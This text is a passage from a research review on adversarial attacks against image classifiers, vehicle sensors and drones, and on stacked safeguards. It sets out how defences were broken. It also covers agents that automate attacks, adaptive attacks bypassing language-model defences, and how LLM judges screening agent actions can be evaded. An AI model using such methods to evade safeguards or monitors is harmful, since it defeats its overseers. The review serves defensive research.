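4. Raise the budget until accuracy falls to zero. If it doesn't fall that far, the attack is at fault, and the testers return to the first step.

Many developers go wrong at the second step. A good objective rises only when the attack gets closer to success. Suppose a defence gives an image of a car a score of 3 for "car" and 1 for "truck", and the attack tries to raise the highest wrong score. It may end with scores of 6 and 4. The objective has risen from 1 to 4, but the answer is still "car". Tramèr and colleagues tested a defence whose developers had used an objective with this flaw. They switched to one that targeted each wrong class in turn and increased as that class's score rose relative to the others, which lowered the defence's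 robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

The budget check in the fourth step needs no knowledge of the defence. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same flat grey. A classifier must then give every image the same answer, so on a test with ten equally common classes it can be right at most 10% of the time. One defence based on error-correcting codes had a published accuracy of nearly 40% at that budget, so the attack used to test it must have missed changes that would fool the classifier. The cause was a numerical fault in how the software combined the networks' outputs. Removing the fault and searching more thoroughly reduced accuracy at the usual budget of about 0.03 from the published 57% to under 5%.

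Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list other signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason:

- An attack with one step does better than an attack with many.
- An attacker who cannot see the model does better than one who can.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A much larger budget barely raises the success rate.

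Talluri's AUTO-ART software can automate some of this screening. In tests on CIFAR-10 models, 92% of the configurations it flagged for misleading gradients actually had them.

### Detectors that caught only yesterday's attacks

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge. Six of the ten did much worse than their developers believed even against the first attacker, who didn't know that a detector existed, because the original tests had used weak attacks. One detector caught 99% of adversarial images made by two simple methods. Against the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

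Another detector, a digit classifier retrained with an eleventh class for adversarial examples, caught 98.5% of the attacks at this stage. The second attacker knew everything about the defence, treated "adversarial" as one more class to avoid, and succeeded every time. The average L2 size of the change rose only 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26.

Carlini and Wagner found that, of the ten detectors, five added no robustness against the informed attacker, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. The largest effect they describe was on digits, where one detector forced the attacker to increase the average change to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice it.

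A developer who stops testing after one failed attack can mistake a flaw in the attack for a strength of the defence. In one of these tests, a detector ran the network many times with parts of it randomly switched off, and raised an alarm if the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the altered images produced by the first attack written to evade it. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to their attack's objective, which varied too much in scale for the optimizer to handle, and they changed their approach.

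### Defences that hid the gradient

By 2018, developers routinely tested defences with attacks that follow the gradient for many steps. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks without offering a proof. Seven of them relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. They had not removed the adversarial examples, but had made the gradient useless for finding them. The paper describes three ways in which this happens:

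- A step in the calculation has no useful slope, for example because it rounds its input. The attacker runs the real defence to get its answer, but uses a smooth approximation of the step to calculate the gradient.
- The defence adds randomness, so the gradient from one run does not apply to the next. The attacker averages the gradients from many runs.
- The defence repeats a calculation so many times that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. The attacker uses an approximation or rewrites the problem to avoid the loop.

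With these techniques, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

Thermometer encoding is one such defence that looked convincing. It replaces each pixel value with a row of binary digits that show which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds the first six thresholds. Its developers wanted to break the near-linear behaviour that lets many small changes add up. By combining the encoding with adversarial training, they reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, compared with about 47% for the best ordinary adversarial training of the time.

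The encoding also hides useful gradients from an attacker. Raising a pixel from 0.66 to 0.69 leaves its code unchanged, so the gradient is zero, as if the pixel didn't matter, but raising it from 0.68 to 0.71 changes a digit. If pixel values are evenly spread, an attacker with a budget of 0.031 can still push more than half of them across a threshold by raising or lowering them. The developers knew that ordinary gradient attacks would not work on the codes and built a special one, but it searched poorly. They then used this weak attack both to train the network and to test it.

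Adversarial examples made on a different model, without access to the defended one, reduced its accuracy to 67%. This result of their own revealed the problem, because an attacker with less knowledge had done better than one who knew everything. Athalye and colleagues replaced each sudden step in the encoding with a gradual ramp when they calculated the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%. Without adversarial training, it fell from 50% to zero. The encoding had made adversarial training less effective, because the network had learned to resist only an attack that rarely found the dangerous changes.

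### Adaptive tests that stopped too early

Almost no developers tested their defences against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and broke every one, using techniques that were already well known. They sent their findings to the developers of all thirteen, and everyone who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

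Often the original test stopped the attack too soon. One defence trained several networks to disagree about the wrong classes, so that a single change to an image would be less likely to fool them all. Its developers reported 48.4% accuracy under an attack of ten steps, each a tenth of the maximum allowed change. Ten such steps can only just reach that maximum, so the attack cannot make up for a step in the wrong direction. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%, and using 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Three attempts per image reduced it to 7%, and a different search method removed the rest.

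Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to hide its gradients. Each layer keeps only its largest signals and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which signals survive, so the output jumps and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to how the output changes nearby. Tramèr and colleagues recovered the general slope by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step of their attack.

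The table compares published results with results under adaptive attacks. Budgets and data sets differ between rows, but the budget is the same within each row.

| Defence | Includes adversarial training | Published accuracy under attack | Accuracy under adaptive attack | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | No | 32.8% | 0.0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend (purification) | No | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
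| Error-correcting codes | No | 57% | Under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Networks trained to disagree | No | 48.4% | 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Thermometer encoding | Yes | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| ME-Net (dropping and rebuilding pixels) | Yes | 50% | 32% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Mixing the input with other images | Yes | About 57% | 43.9% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Yes | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |

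Most of the defences that kept a useful share of their accuracy included adversarial training, which probably accounts for nearly all the accuracy they kept. The network behind the image-mixing defence scored 42.5% without the mixing and 43.9% with it. ME-Net did worse than adversarial training alone, which reached over 40% with the same network design. In k-Winners-Take-All, the added component eliminated the benefit of adversarial training.

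### Purification and its randomness

Diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and then removes it, looked like an exception for several years. It is random and runs a large network many times in a row, and both features hide gradients. An earlier purifier, PixelDefend, had similar protection. Its developers thought the long chain of calculations made an attack on the whole system impractical, but Athalye and colleagues got past it by approximating the gradient.

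Later work gradually removed the same protection from diffusion-based purifiers. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that purifiers that add only a little noise are vulnerable, because a short chain makes the gradient easier to compute. Adding much more noise also failed, because it destroyed too much of the image. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) then tested purifiers against an attacker who also knows the random noise they will use, and found that the purifiers had little ability to remove the attack. Their apparent strength came mainly from randomness, which kept the attacker from finding an effective direction.

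According to Talluri, Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that the defence collapses once testers compute the gradients correctly and sample the randomness properly. Earlier tests had often purified each image only once. If each altered image fools the system in 30% of runs, a single run per image would suggest 70% robust accuracy. But an attacker who can try ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, if the runs are independent. A camera passing a road sign gives the attacker those repeated tries without any effort.

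Purifying the image many times and taking a majority vote would give the right answer in this example. But Kassis and colleagues also broke defences that use voting, so their attack must be able to fool the purifier in far more than an occasional run. Xiao and colleagues, a separate team, reached the same conclusion about purification with their own test method.

*TARO* (2026) reports that two diffusion purifiers have 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a further attack from Kassis and colleagues, which makes broad, smooth changes that resemble natural variation and that a purifier is therefore unlikely to remove. The attack limits how different the image looks rather than how much each pixel changes, so this result is not comparable with results at 8/255. TARO is itself a new purifier, and its developers found it substantially more robust to the same attack. In their tests, it also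 withstood images made to fool one of the older purifiers. Given the record of developers' own tests, outsiders need to confirm TARO's robustness with an attack designed for it.

### Can a machine do the breaking?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. This matters to defenders because a shortage of experts limits how many systems attackers can study. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested the claim in *AutoAdvExBench* by giving defences to agents, which are language models that can write and run code without supervision. Their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the defences from a teaching course, whose code was written to be easy to analyse, and 37% of the defences in researchers' original code. The best single model in the July 2025 version, Claude Opus 4, broke 79% and 30%.

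A defence counts as broken if its accuracy under attack falls below half of its clean accuracy, so the unbroken 63% are not necessarily safe. Even a perfect attacker would not break every defence by this measure. For example, the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues keeps just over half of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, so it would count as unbroken.

The March version by Carlini and colleagues contained 24 course exercises and 51 implementations of published defences. The agent that did best on the published code broke 11 of the 51. In half of its 40 failures, it never began an attack because it could not get the defence to run in a usable form. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the software library TensorFlow. When an agent got a simple one-step attack to work, it nearly always managed the full attack. Running an agent cost between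 $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

These failures were mostly programming errors, and language models have become much better programmers since mid-2025, so the 37% is best read as a minimum for today's models. Evidence from 2026 supports this reading, although it concerns attacks on language models rather than image classifiers. In *Claudini* (2026), agents improved attack algorithms through repeated trials, and the resulting algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper treats this result as a lower limit on what such agents can do.

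Defences for language models have fared no better than those for images. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks bypassed twelve of them, most with attack success rates above 90%, although most of the developers had reported rates near zero.

### What has lasted

The record supports NIST's choice of adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the most promising defences, for two different reasons.

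Adversarial training has lasted because it doesn't depend on the attacker's search failing. The trained model's gradients remain useful to an attacker, so a gradient attack gives a realistic estimate of robustness, and a stronger attack lowers that estimate only slightly. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the 47% accuracy of Madry and colleagues' network in 2018, and AutoAttack later reduced it only to 44.04%. Another set of adversarially trained models, built to reject suspicious inputs, lost much more accuracy when Tramèr and colleagues corrected their attack's objective. Doubling the number of steps and adding ten random restarts then lowered accuracy by only one more point, which suggests that the remaining robustness was real.

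Adversarial training still fails on many inputs, and attackers can switch to a kind of change that the training left out. Published robustness figures may also be too high. Talluri cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Adding a component to a hardened model can weaken the attack used in training without anyone noticing, as happened with thermometer encoding and k-Winners-Take-All.

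Randomized smoothing and formal verification have lasted because they can certify that no attack within a stated budget will succeed on a given input. An ordinary defence has no such guarantee, so a single working attack can discredit it. Athalye and colleagues left two defences that came with proofs out of their tests for this reason. Smoothing uses random noise, as diffusion purification does, but its certified accuracy doesn't depend on how well any attack performs.

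An adaptive attacker therefore gets around the proof by making a change that the budget does not cover. The attacker can also look for faults in the verification software. Talluri notes that a set of test networks revealed bugs in three established verifiers.

### What limited access is worth

Defenders reply that white-box tests are too pessimistic. Few attackers have the model's weights and the full details of its defence, and security engineers in other fields accept measures that only make an attack slower or more expensive, such as a lock that stops most thieves but that an expert can open in ten minutes. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examines nine defences to see whether those that fail against a white-box attacker could still be effective against a weaker one.

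Carlini and Wagner's third attacker knew what kind of detector was in use but had neither its weights nor its training data, and so built a substitute from different data. Against the digit classifier with the eleventh class, images made on the substitute fooled the real system 98% of the time. Keeping the model secret more than doubled the average change needed, from 2.26 for the attacker with full access to 5.3. The detector added only 4%, since an undefended classifier required a change of 5.1 under the same conditions.

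Transferred attacks, which are developed on a substitute model and then used against the target, are often unreliable. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best usually succeed less than half the time, and that the substitute has to be very similar to the target. Two networks with the same design can differ greatly internally if they start training from different random weights. So a manufacturer that keeps its model secret gains some protection, especially if the attacker has only one chance. The protection weakens if the attacker can prepare many candidates and discard the failures in private.

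Attackers who can query the system don't need a substitute model. Usually 1,000 queries are enough, which takes less than 17 minutes at one query per second. Some query methods use only the model's final label, and Tramèr and colleagues found that these methods can match gradient attacks if they run for long enough.

Query attacks don't use the model's gradient, which weakens the defenders' reply. A defence that works only by hiding the gradient gives the least protection against the attackers whom the reply describes as typical. Randomised defences are a partial exception. Query methods do badly when the same query gets different answers, and the attacker has to repeat each query to average out the noise. If that takes 40 repetitions, 1,000 queries become 40,000, or about 11 hours at one a second.

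Whether 11 hours matters depends on where the attacker does the work. An online service can notice 40,000 similar queries and suspend the account long before the attack succeeds. If the target is a car or medical device that anyone can buy, the attacker can run the queries overnight in a workshop, or extract the weights and work with full access to the model. The attacker also has to do this only once per model, because a sticker that works on one car will probably work on others that run the same software.

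The same applies to white-box attacks that need a lot of computation. The attack on k-Winners-Take-All took 100 steps with 20,000 gradients each, or two million gradients for a single image. At an assumed rate of 10,000 gradients a second for such a small network, that is a little over three minutes. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Their rule is right for a product that other people will possess for years, but too strict for a service that can limit or monitor queries.

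## Do attacks on models cause harm in the field?

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far, and most of these attacks ended once the model gave a wrong answer. Defenders disagree about whether such results predict accidents. Those who harden models treat a fooled model as a hazard in itself, because nobody can foresee every situation in which a wrong answer will matter. Those who protect the surrounding system reply that a vehicle has many chances to correct a mistake before anyone gets hurt. Many security engineers in industry doubt that attackers will use these methods, since easier ones exist.

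The evidence comes in four strengths:

1. A model gives a wrong answer when researchers alter a data file.
2. A model gives a wrong answer about a physical object, such as a printed sign in front of a camera.
3. A whole system misbehaves. For example, a car drives through a stop sign.
4. Somebody attacks a system in service in order to do harm.

Most published work does not show that an attack causes harm in the field. Curran and colleagues observe that researchers who attack vehicle sensors rarely establish whether the attack would make the vehicle do anything dangerous, and that the few who do cover a narrow range of situations.

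### From a missed sign to a missed stop

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks that fool an object detector also cause traffic violations. They printed full-size stop signs with the strongest published attacks on them, filmed the signs at distances from 45 m down to 4 m, and recorded how often four object detectors found them. They then simulated a car that detected the signs at the rates recorded for each distance. After detection, the car used a tracker to follow objects from frame to frame, then a planner and a controller.

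The detectors missed the altered signs in 5% to 71% of frames, depending on the attack and the detector. The car stopped correctly in all ten runs at each of three speeds between 25 and 35 mph.

Even the 71% overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over nine distance bands, and beyond 20 m that detector could not find an unaltered sign either. Averaged the same way, the detector missed the unaltered sign 66% of the time, so the attack added only about five percentage points.

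The attacks also worked best at distances where missing the sign mattered least. The car needs about 15 m to brake from 30 mph. Between 20 m and 15 m from the altered sign, one of the other detectors still found it in 90.4% of frames. The car covers those 5 m in 0.37 seconds, or about seven frames at 20 frames a second. If the frames were independent, the attack would hide the sign in all seven about once in 13 million approaches.

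The first attacks failed because they targeted only the detector, so their failure does not prove that such cars are safe. When Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the attack around the whole vehicle, the rate of violations rose by about 70 percentage points. Similarly, a defence can withstand fixed attacks and still be broken by an adaptive attacker.

### Testing cars that people can buy

Several of the same researchers then tested real cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented in 2025 at NDSS, a leading security conference. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from best-selling brands and drove them past altered signs in a rooftop car park. They used stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs to test three published attacks designed to hide a sign, each prepared on two substitute recognition models.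 An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

Of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three. Both successes hid a stop sign from the same car. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But one of the two successful attacks had fooled unfamiliar models less than 20% of the time in its developers' own tests, so laboratory results can underestimate the danger to a particular product as well as overestimate it.

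The number of runs was small, and an attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row. The cars also drove at only 5 mph, for safety. At that speed a car has 22 seconds to detect the sign over the last 50 m, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph. Hiding a sign may be easier on a real road, where cars drive faster.

### Cars that remember signs

Wang, Xie and colleagues found one likely reason for the low success rate. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove the car past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for at most about three seconds, but these three kept it until they had passed the sign's position.

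An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that doesn't exist has to succeed only once. If the car has m separate chances to detect a sign, and the attack works on each with probability p, the chances of success are:

hiding a real sign = p^m

faking a sign = 1 − (1 − p)^m

If an attack has a 50% chance of working on each of five independent frames, hiding an object succeeds 3% of the time because the attack must work on every frame, while faking one succeeds 97% of the time because the attack needs to work only once. Averaging over frames would give 50% for both.

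The researchers applied a fuller version of this formula, in which p can vary with distance, to measurements of the three hiding attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) on printed stop signs. The last row of the table covers six detectors that the attacks were not built for, so it is not directly comparable with the other rows.

| Attack | Attacker's access to the detector | Average success over frames | Calculated success against a car with a memory |
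|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | Full | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | Full | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | Full | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| Average of all three | None | 39.1% | 12.6% |

SIB's developers also designed a fake sign. Its success rate, calculated by the same method, was 87.6% with full access and 64.2% without. The team tested only hiding attacks on the four cars, so the study has no results from real vehicles for fake signs, the kind of attack that a memory makes easier.

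Memory also cannot explain all the results, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed to display the stop sign has it. The cars' models probably differ from the substitutes in other ways that affect the results, but manufacturers do not publish their models.

### Systems that did misbehave

Some researchers have made complete products behave dangerously. Xie and colleagues used a patterned umbrella to make commercial drones fly closer to the person they were following. A following drone constantly adjusts its position to match its estimate of distance, so a persistent error in that estimate keeps bringing it closer. The team used a net gun to catch a DJI Mini 4 Pro that had started 12 m away, and knocked down another drone with the umbrella. The attack can also get past leading consistency checks.

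According to *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), most attacks that corrupt a model's steering angle make the vehicle leave its path, and some make it hit objects such as side walls. The survey also finds that attacks work better when they target a particular error in a particular situation than when they cause arbitrary errors.

The strongest recent evidence on cars concerns errors in measuring distance. A stereo camera takes two images through lenses set side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and calculates its distance from how far it shifts between them, since nearby objects shift more than distant ones. If an object 10 m away shifts by 20 pixels, a measured shift of 10 pixels would put it at 20 m. On a repeating pattern, many points look alike, so the software can match a stripe in one image with the neighbouring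 stripe in the other and get the distance wrong.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, exploited this weakness with simple patterns. They tested two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a system that combines stereo images with LiDAR, and two commercial cameras. On one camera, the ZED2, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 m farther away or 12 m nearer than it was. In a real driving test, an attack lasting half a second triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. In simulations, the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h.

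The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and part of the vehicle then seemed closer than it was. Overestimating the distance could be worse. At 40 km/h, a car travels about 6 m in the half-second before its brakes engage and another 10 m while braking, so it needs about 16 m to stop. If it consistently judged an obstacle to be 20 m farther away than it was, it would hit the obstacle before it began to brake. A radar that measured the distance separately might prevent this.

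The best existing defences did not stop the attack. Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose a new one that detects and suppresses false distances using the similarity scores from the matching process. Adversarial training on small pixel changes would be an odd remedy, because the fault comes from how stereo cameras sample and match images, and the attacker does not need to know any network's gradients. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that the same error can arise without an attacker, for example from the stripes of a fence. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to fix it even if they expect no attacks.

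*Cross-Modal Phantom* (April 2026) describes an attack on vehicles that combine a camera with LiDAR. Designers often rely on one sensor to expose a false reading from the other, but this attack creates a false object in the same place in both, so the two readings seem to confirm each other. The evidence is weaker than the stereo study's because the researchers added the false object to the sensor data in a simulation instead of producing false readings in the sensors on a car. An attacker on a road would have to keep the two false readings aligned while the vehicle moved.

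### What real attackers do

People do attack deployed machine-learning systems, mostly for money. Vassilev and colleagues describe attempts to defeat ID.me, a face-recognition service that several US states used to check claims for unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020, the service found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it. People wore masks, presented deepfakes or used pictures of somebody else. Prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the system, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

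The best-known study of attackers' techniques is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). The researchers obtained records from a security company that detects phishing pages, which imitate well-known websites to steal passwords. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the researchers found 100 adversarial inputs among 4,600 that the company's detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none seemed to have used an optimization method.

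In slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues reported about 9,000 uncertain pages for July 2022. They examined only some of the pages closely, so the 100 adversarial pages do not measure how common such attacks are.

The sample is also biased towards crude attacks because of how it was collected. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how one commercial detector sorts pages. The detector blocks a page if it is highly confident that the page imitates a brand, treats the page as harmless if its confidence is low, and sends only the pages in between to human analysts. A skilful attack would make the page look harmless to the detector, so neither the analysts nor researchers who study their queue would see it.

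A phishing page that evades a detector must also fool people, whereas a sticker on a road sign has to fool only the car. Draganovic and colleagues showed evasive pages to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Some pages deceived most of them, including IT experts, while others were easy to recognise. Yuan, Hao and colleagues ran studies with 470 people for *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) and found that real evasive pages were easier to spot than ordinary phishing pages. A change that gets a page past the detector can therefore reduce the number of people it deceives.

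Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that real attackers seldom use gradients because they choose the easiest method that works. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Real systems also reveal less to attackers than laboratory setups do. Facebook's spam filter, for example, has several layers that each combine machine learning with other techniques, and it responds with a delay, so a spammer cannot easily tell what caused a rejection.

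*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* supports part of this argument with a survey of 271 practitioners. All the threat models it examined apply to some systems in use, but research often assumes attackers have information they usually lack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the conclusion for software that detects network intrusions, and argues that simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical. Its claim about real attackers comes from Apruzzese and colleagues and is not independent evidence.

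The title of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* is more definite than its evidence. The slides' discussion of whether real attackers compute gradients ends with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

### When gradients are the easier way

By the same reasoning, we should expect attackers to use gradients wherever that takes the least effort. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case in Gmail. Scanning every attachment with every tool would be too slow, so Gmail first identifies each file's type, partly with a model called Magika, and then sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. An attacker who fools Magika can get a malicious document sent to the wrong scanner, which is easier than defeating the right one.

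Google had released Magika publicly, and Gmail used the same weights, so anyone could study the model with full access. Nasr and colleagues fooled Magika in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes of a file. They also showed that altered malware could get through the whole system, testing this with Gmail's permission and without sending anything to other users. The 90% rate applies only to Magika, not to the full system.

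The team then developed a defence, which Google has deployed. Against the defended model, a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The defence makes attacks harder but not impossible. Nasr and colleagues consider this the right aim, since the model only has to stop being the weakest part of the system. However, an attacker can send many emails, and five independent attempts would have a 67% chance of at least one success.

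Nasr and colleagues agree that very few real attackers have used gradients to cause harm. Their case shows that this can depend on an ordinary decision, such as publishing a model. A manufacturer that builds a vehicle or medical device around a public model gives attackers the same opportunity to use gradients.

### Why is the record so thin?

The sources here contain no confirmed malicious adversarial attack on a model in a vehicle, aircraft, medical device or industrial plant. The real-world evasion attacks that Vassilev and colleagues described in 2025 involved face recognition, phishing and malware, and researchers carried out the malware attacks to demonstrate a weakness. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by an adversarial example.

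The evidence can be read as showing that the risk is low. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real cases, mostly from MITRE's catalogue. In some, academics attacked real products without malice, and it is unclear who would want to do the same maliciously. Somebody who wants cars to miss a stop sign can remove or cover it, which would also affect human drivers. The tests on commercial cars suggest that many published attacks would fail anyway.

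The other reading is that attackers have had little to gain so far, and that investigators would miss most attacks. Defrauding a benefits system makes money and can be repeated, while crashing a stranger's car earns nothing. Extortion or sabotage of a whole fleet might pay. Public records can also miss attacks. In the phishing study, Apruzzese and colleagues found nothing in the public record, but they found 100 adversarial pages in a company's own data. An attack would be harder to identify from a crash than from a web page, because a sticker may be gone before anyone examines the scene, and a striped pattern that misled a stereo camera would look like an ordinary part of the street.

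The lack of recorded attacks is good evidence against frequent attacks, but very weak evidence against a few. If investigators recognised one attack in 20, there would be a 60% chance (0.95^10) that ten attacks would all go unrecorded. For 100 attacks, the chance would be 0.6%.

Attacks on safety-critical models are probably rare today, whether because they are difficult or because attackers gain little from them. They may stay rare if the reason is difficulty, but if it is lack of reward, they could become more common as more driverless vehicles enter service and AI agents reduce the skill an attack requires. A manufacturer whose product will be on the road for 20 years cannot assume that today's rate will last.

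Operators could help decide between these interpretations by keeping the raw sensor data from before every crash or unexplained emergency stop, so that investigators could check it for signs of tampering. Meanwhile, the known cases give testers a reason to start with simple methods, such as blurred images, covered logos and repeating patterns, alongside gradient-based attacks.

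## Do several defences together protect better than one?

Manufacturers cannot know which attacks their products will meet, so nearly every safety guide tells them to use several defences, an approach that engineers call defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the usual picture of it: slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. The advice seldom comes with figures. In the words of *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". (A layer here is one defence in a stack, not a layer of a neural network.)

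### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose two layers each miss 10% of attacks, and an attack succeeds only if both miss it. If their failures are independent, the second layer misses 10% of the attacks that get past the first, so 1% of all attacks succeed. If the layers tend to miss the same attacks, and the second misses 60% of those that get past the first, 6% succeed. The second layer then lowers the success rate by four percentage points instead of nine.

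Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers that judge the same input:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that each layer misses on its own, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. ρ is 0 when the layers fail independently, and about 0.56 in the example with 6%.

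Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, converts such results into the number of independent layers that would give the same protection. If the layers are equally good, this number is the logarithm of the stack's miss rate divided by the logarithm of a single layer's miss rate. A stack that misses 6% when each layer misses 10% is equivalent to 1.2 independent layers. Yang measured checks that approve or block the actions of AI agents. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions and together missed 5.2%, so the pair was equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers. One of those judges and a set of fixed rules together missed 1.3%, close to what independence predicts. Nobody was trying to defeat the checks, so the figures describe only ordinary failures.

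Yang also found that a layer's own accuracy poorly predicts how much it adds to the combined defence. With an extra pack of rules, the rules missed a fifth fewer dangerous actions, but any three of the judges would already have stopped every action that the pack newly caught.

Failures are often correlated because some inputs are hard for every system. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. The paper also describes a recent test of programs written by different AI models. A majority vote among five of them improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent. Layers can also share a cause of failure, as two cameras do behind one dirty windscreen. *Physics in Safety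 and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, warns that deliberately choosing different designs supports independence but does not guarantee it.

### When the attacker aims at the whole stack

Combining defences helps much less against an attacker who adapts to them. Suppose an attacker prepares 10,000 stickers, and two independent layers each miss 10% of them. About 100 stickers pass both. An attacker who can test in private will use one of those 100, so the 1% miss rate measured in the laboratory is a poor measure of the danger on the road.

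*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested whether combining defences helps, using a CIFAR-10 classifier and three detectors. The combined defence raised an alarm if any detector flagged an image. Fooling the classifier alone took an average L2 change of 0.11. Fooling the classifier and all three detectors took 0.18, which is about 60% more but still invisible to people.

Attacks designed for one of the three detectors often fooled the others. Two of the detectors were networks trained to recognise attacked images, and the third was a statistical test on the classifier's features. Attacks on either trained detector also fooled the statistical test more than 90% of the time, so adding the test to a trained detector gave almost no extra protection. Attacks on the statistical test fooled the trained detectors only about 20% of the time. How much protection a defence adds therefore depends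 on which other defences are already in place.

*ATHENA* (2020) argues the opposite. It trains many classifiers, each on differently transformed images, and combines their votes. No small set of transformations worked against every attack, but a large and varied set worked against more of them. This is a good argument for combining defences when attackers use fixed methods, but a weaker one when they adapt, because one search can target all the classifiers at once. In the 2017 experiments, such a search fooled a similar group of specialist classifiers on every handwritten digit tried, though it needed changes 81% larger than those needed to fool a single classifier.

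Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the most complete recent test, on seven safeguards meant to stop a chatbot from answering harmful requests. They attacked each safeguard alone and then the safeguards combined, using an attacker who knew the defence each time. Without any safeguard, 74% of attacks succeeded. The table shows the results for six of the safeguards.

| Six safeguards, without the strongest | Attacks that succeed |
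|---|---|
| Best single safeguard | 65% |
| All six, if their failures were independent | 14% |
| All six, predicted from the requests that beat each one separately | 47% |
| All six, attacked together | 57% |

The stack beat its best single safeguard by about seven percentage points after rounding, but multiplying the separate rates would have predicted a gain of about 50. None of the four pairs the researchers tested did better than its stronger safeguard alone. The seventh safeguard, a separate model that judges requests and answers, let through only 3% of attacks on its own, and adding the other six made no measurable difference. Under a second method of attack, however, this safeguard let through 19%.

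### Fooling two sensors with one object

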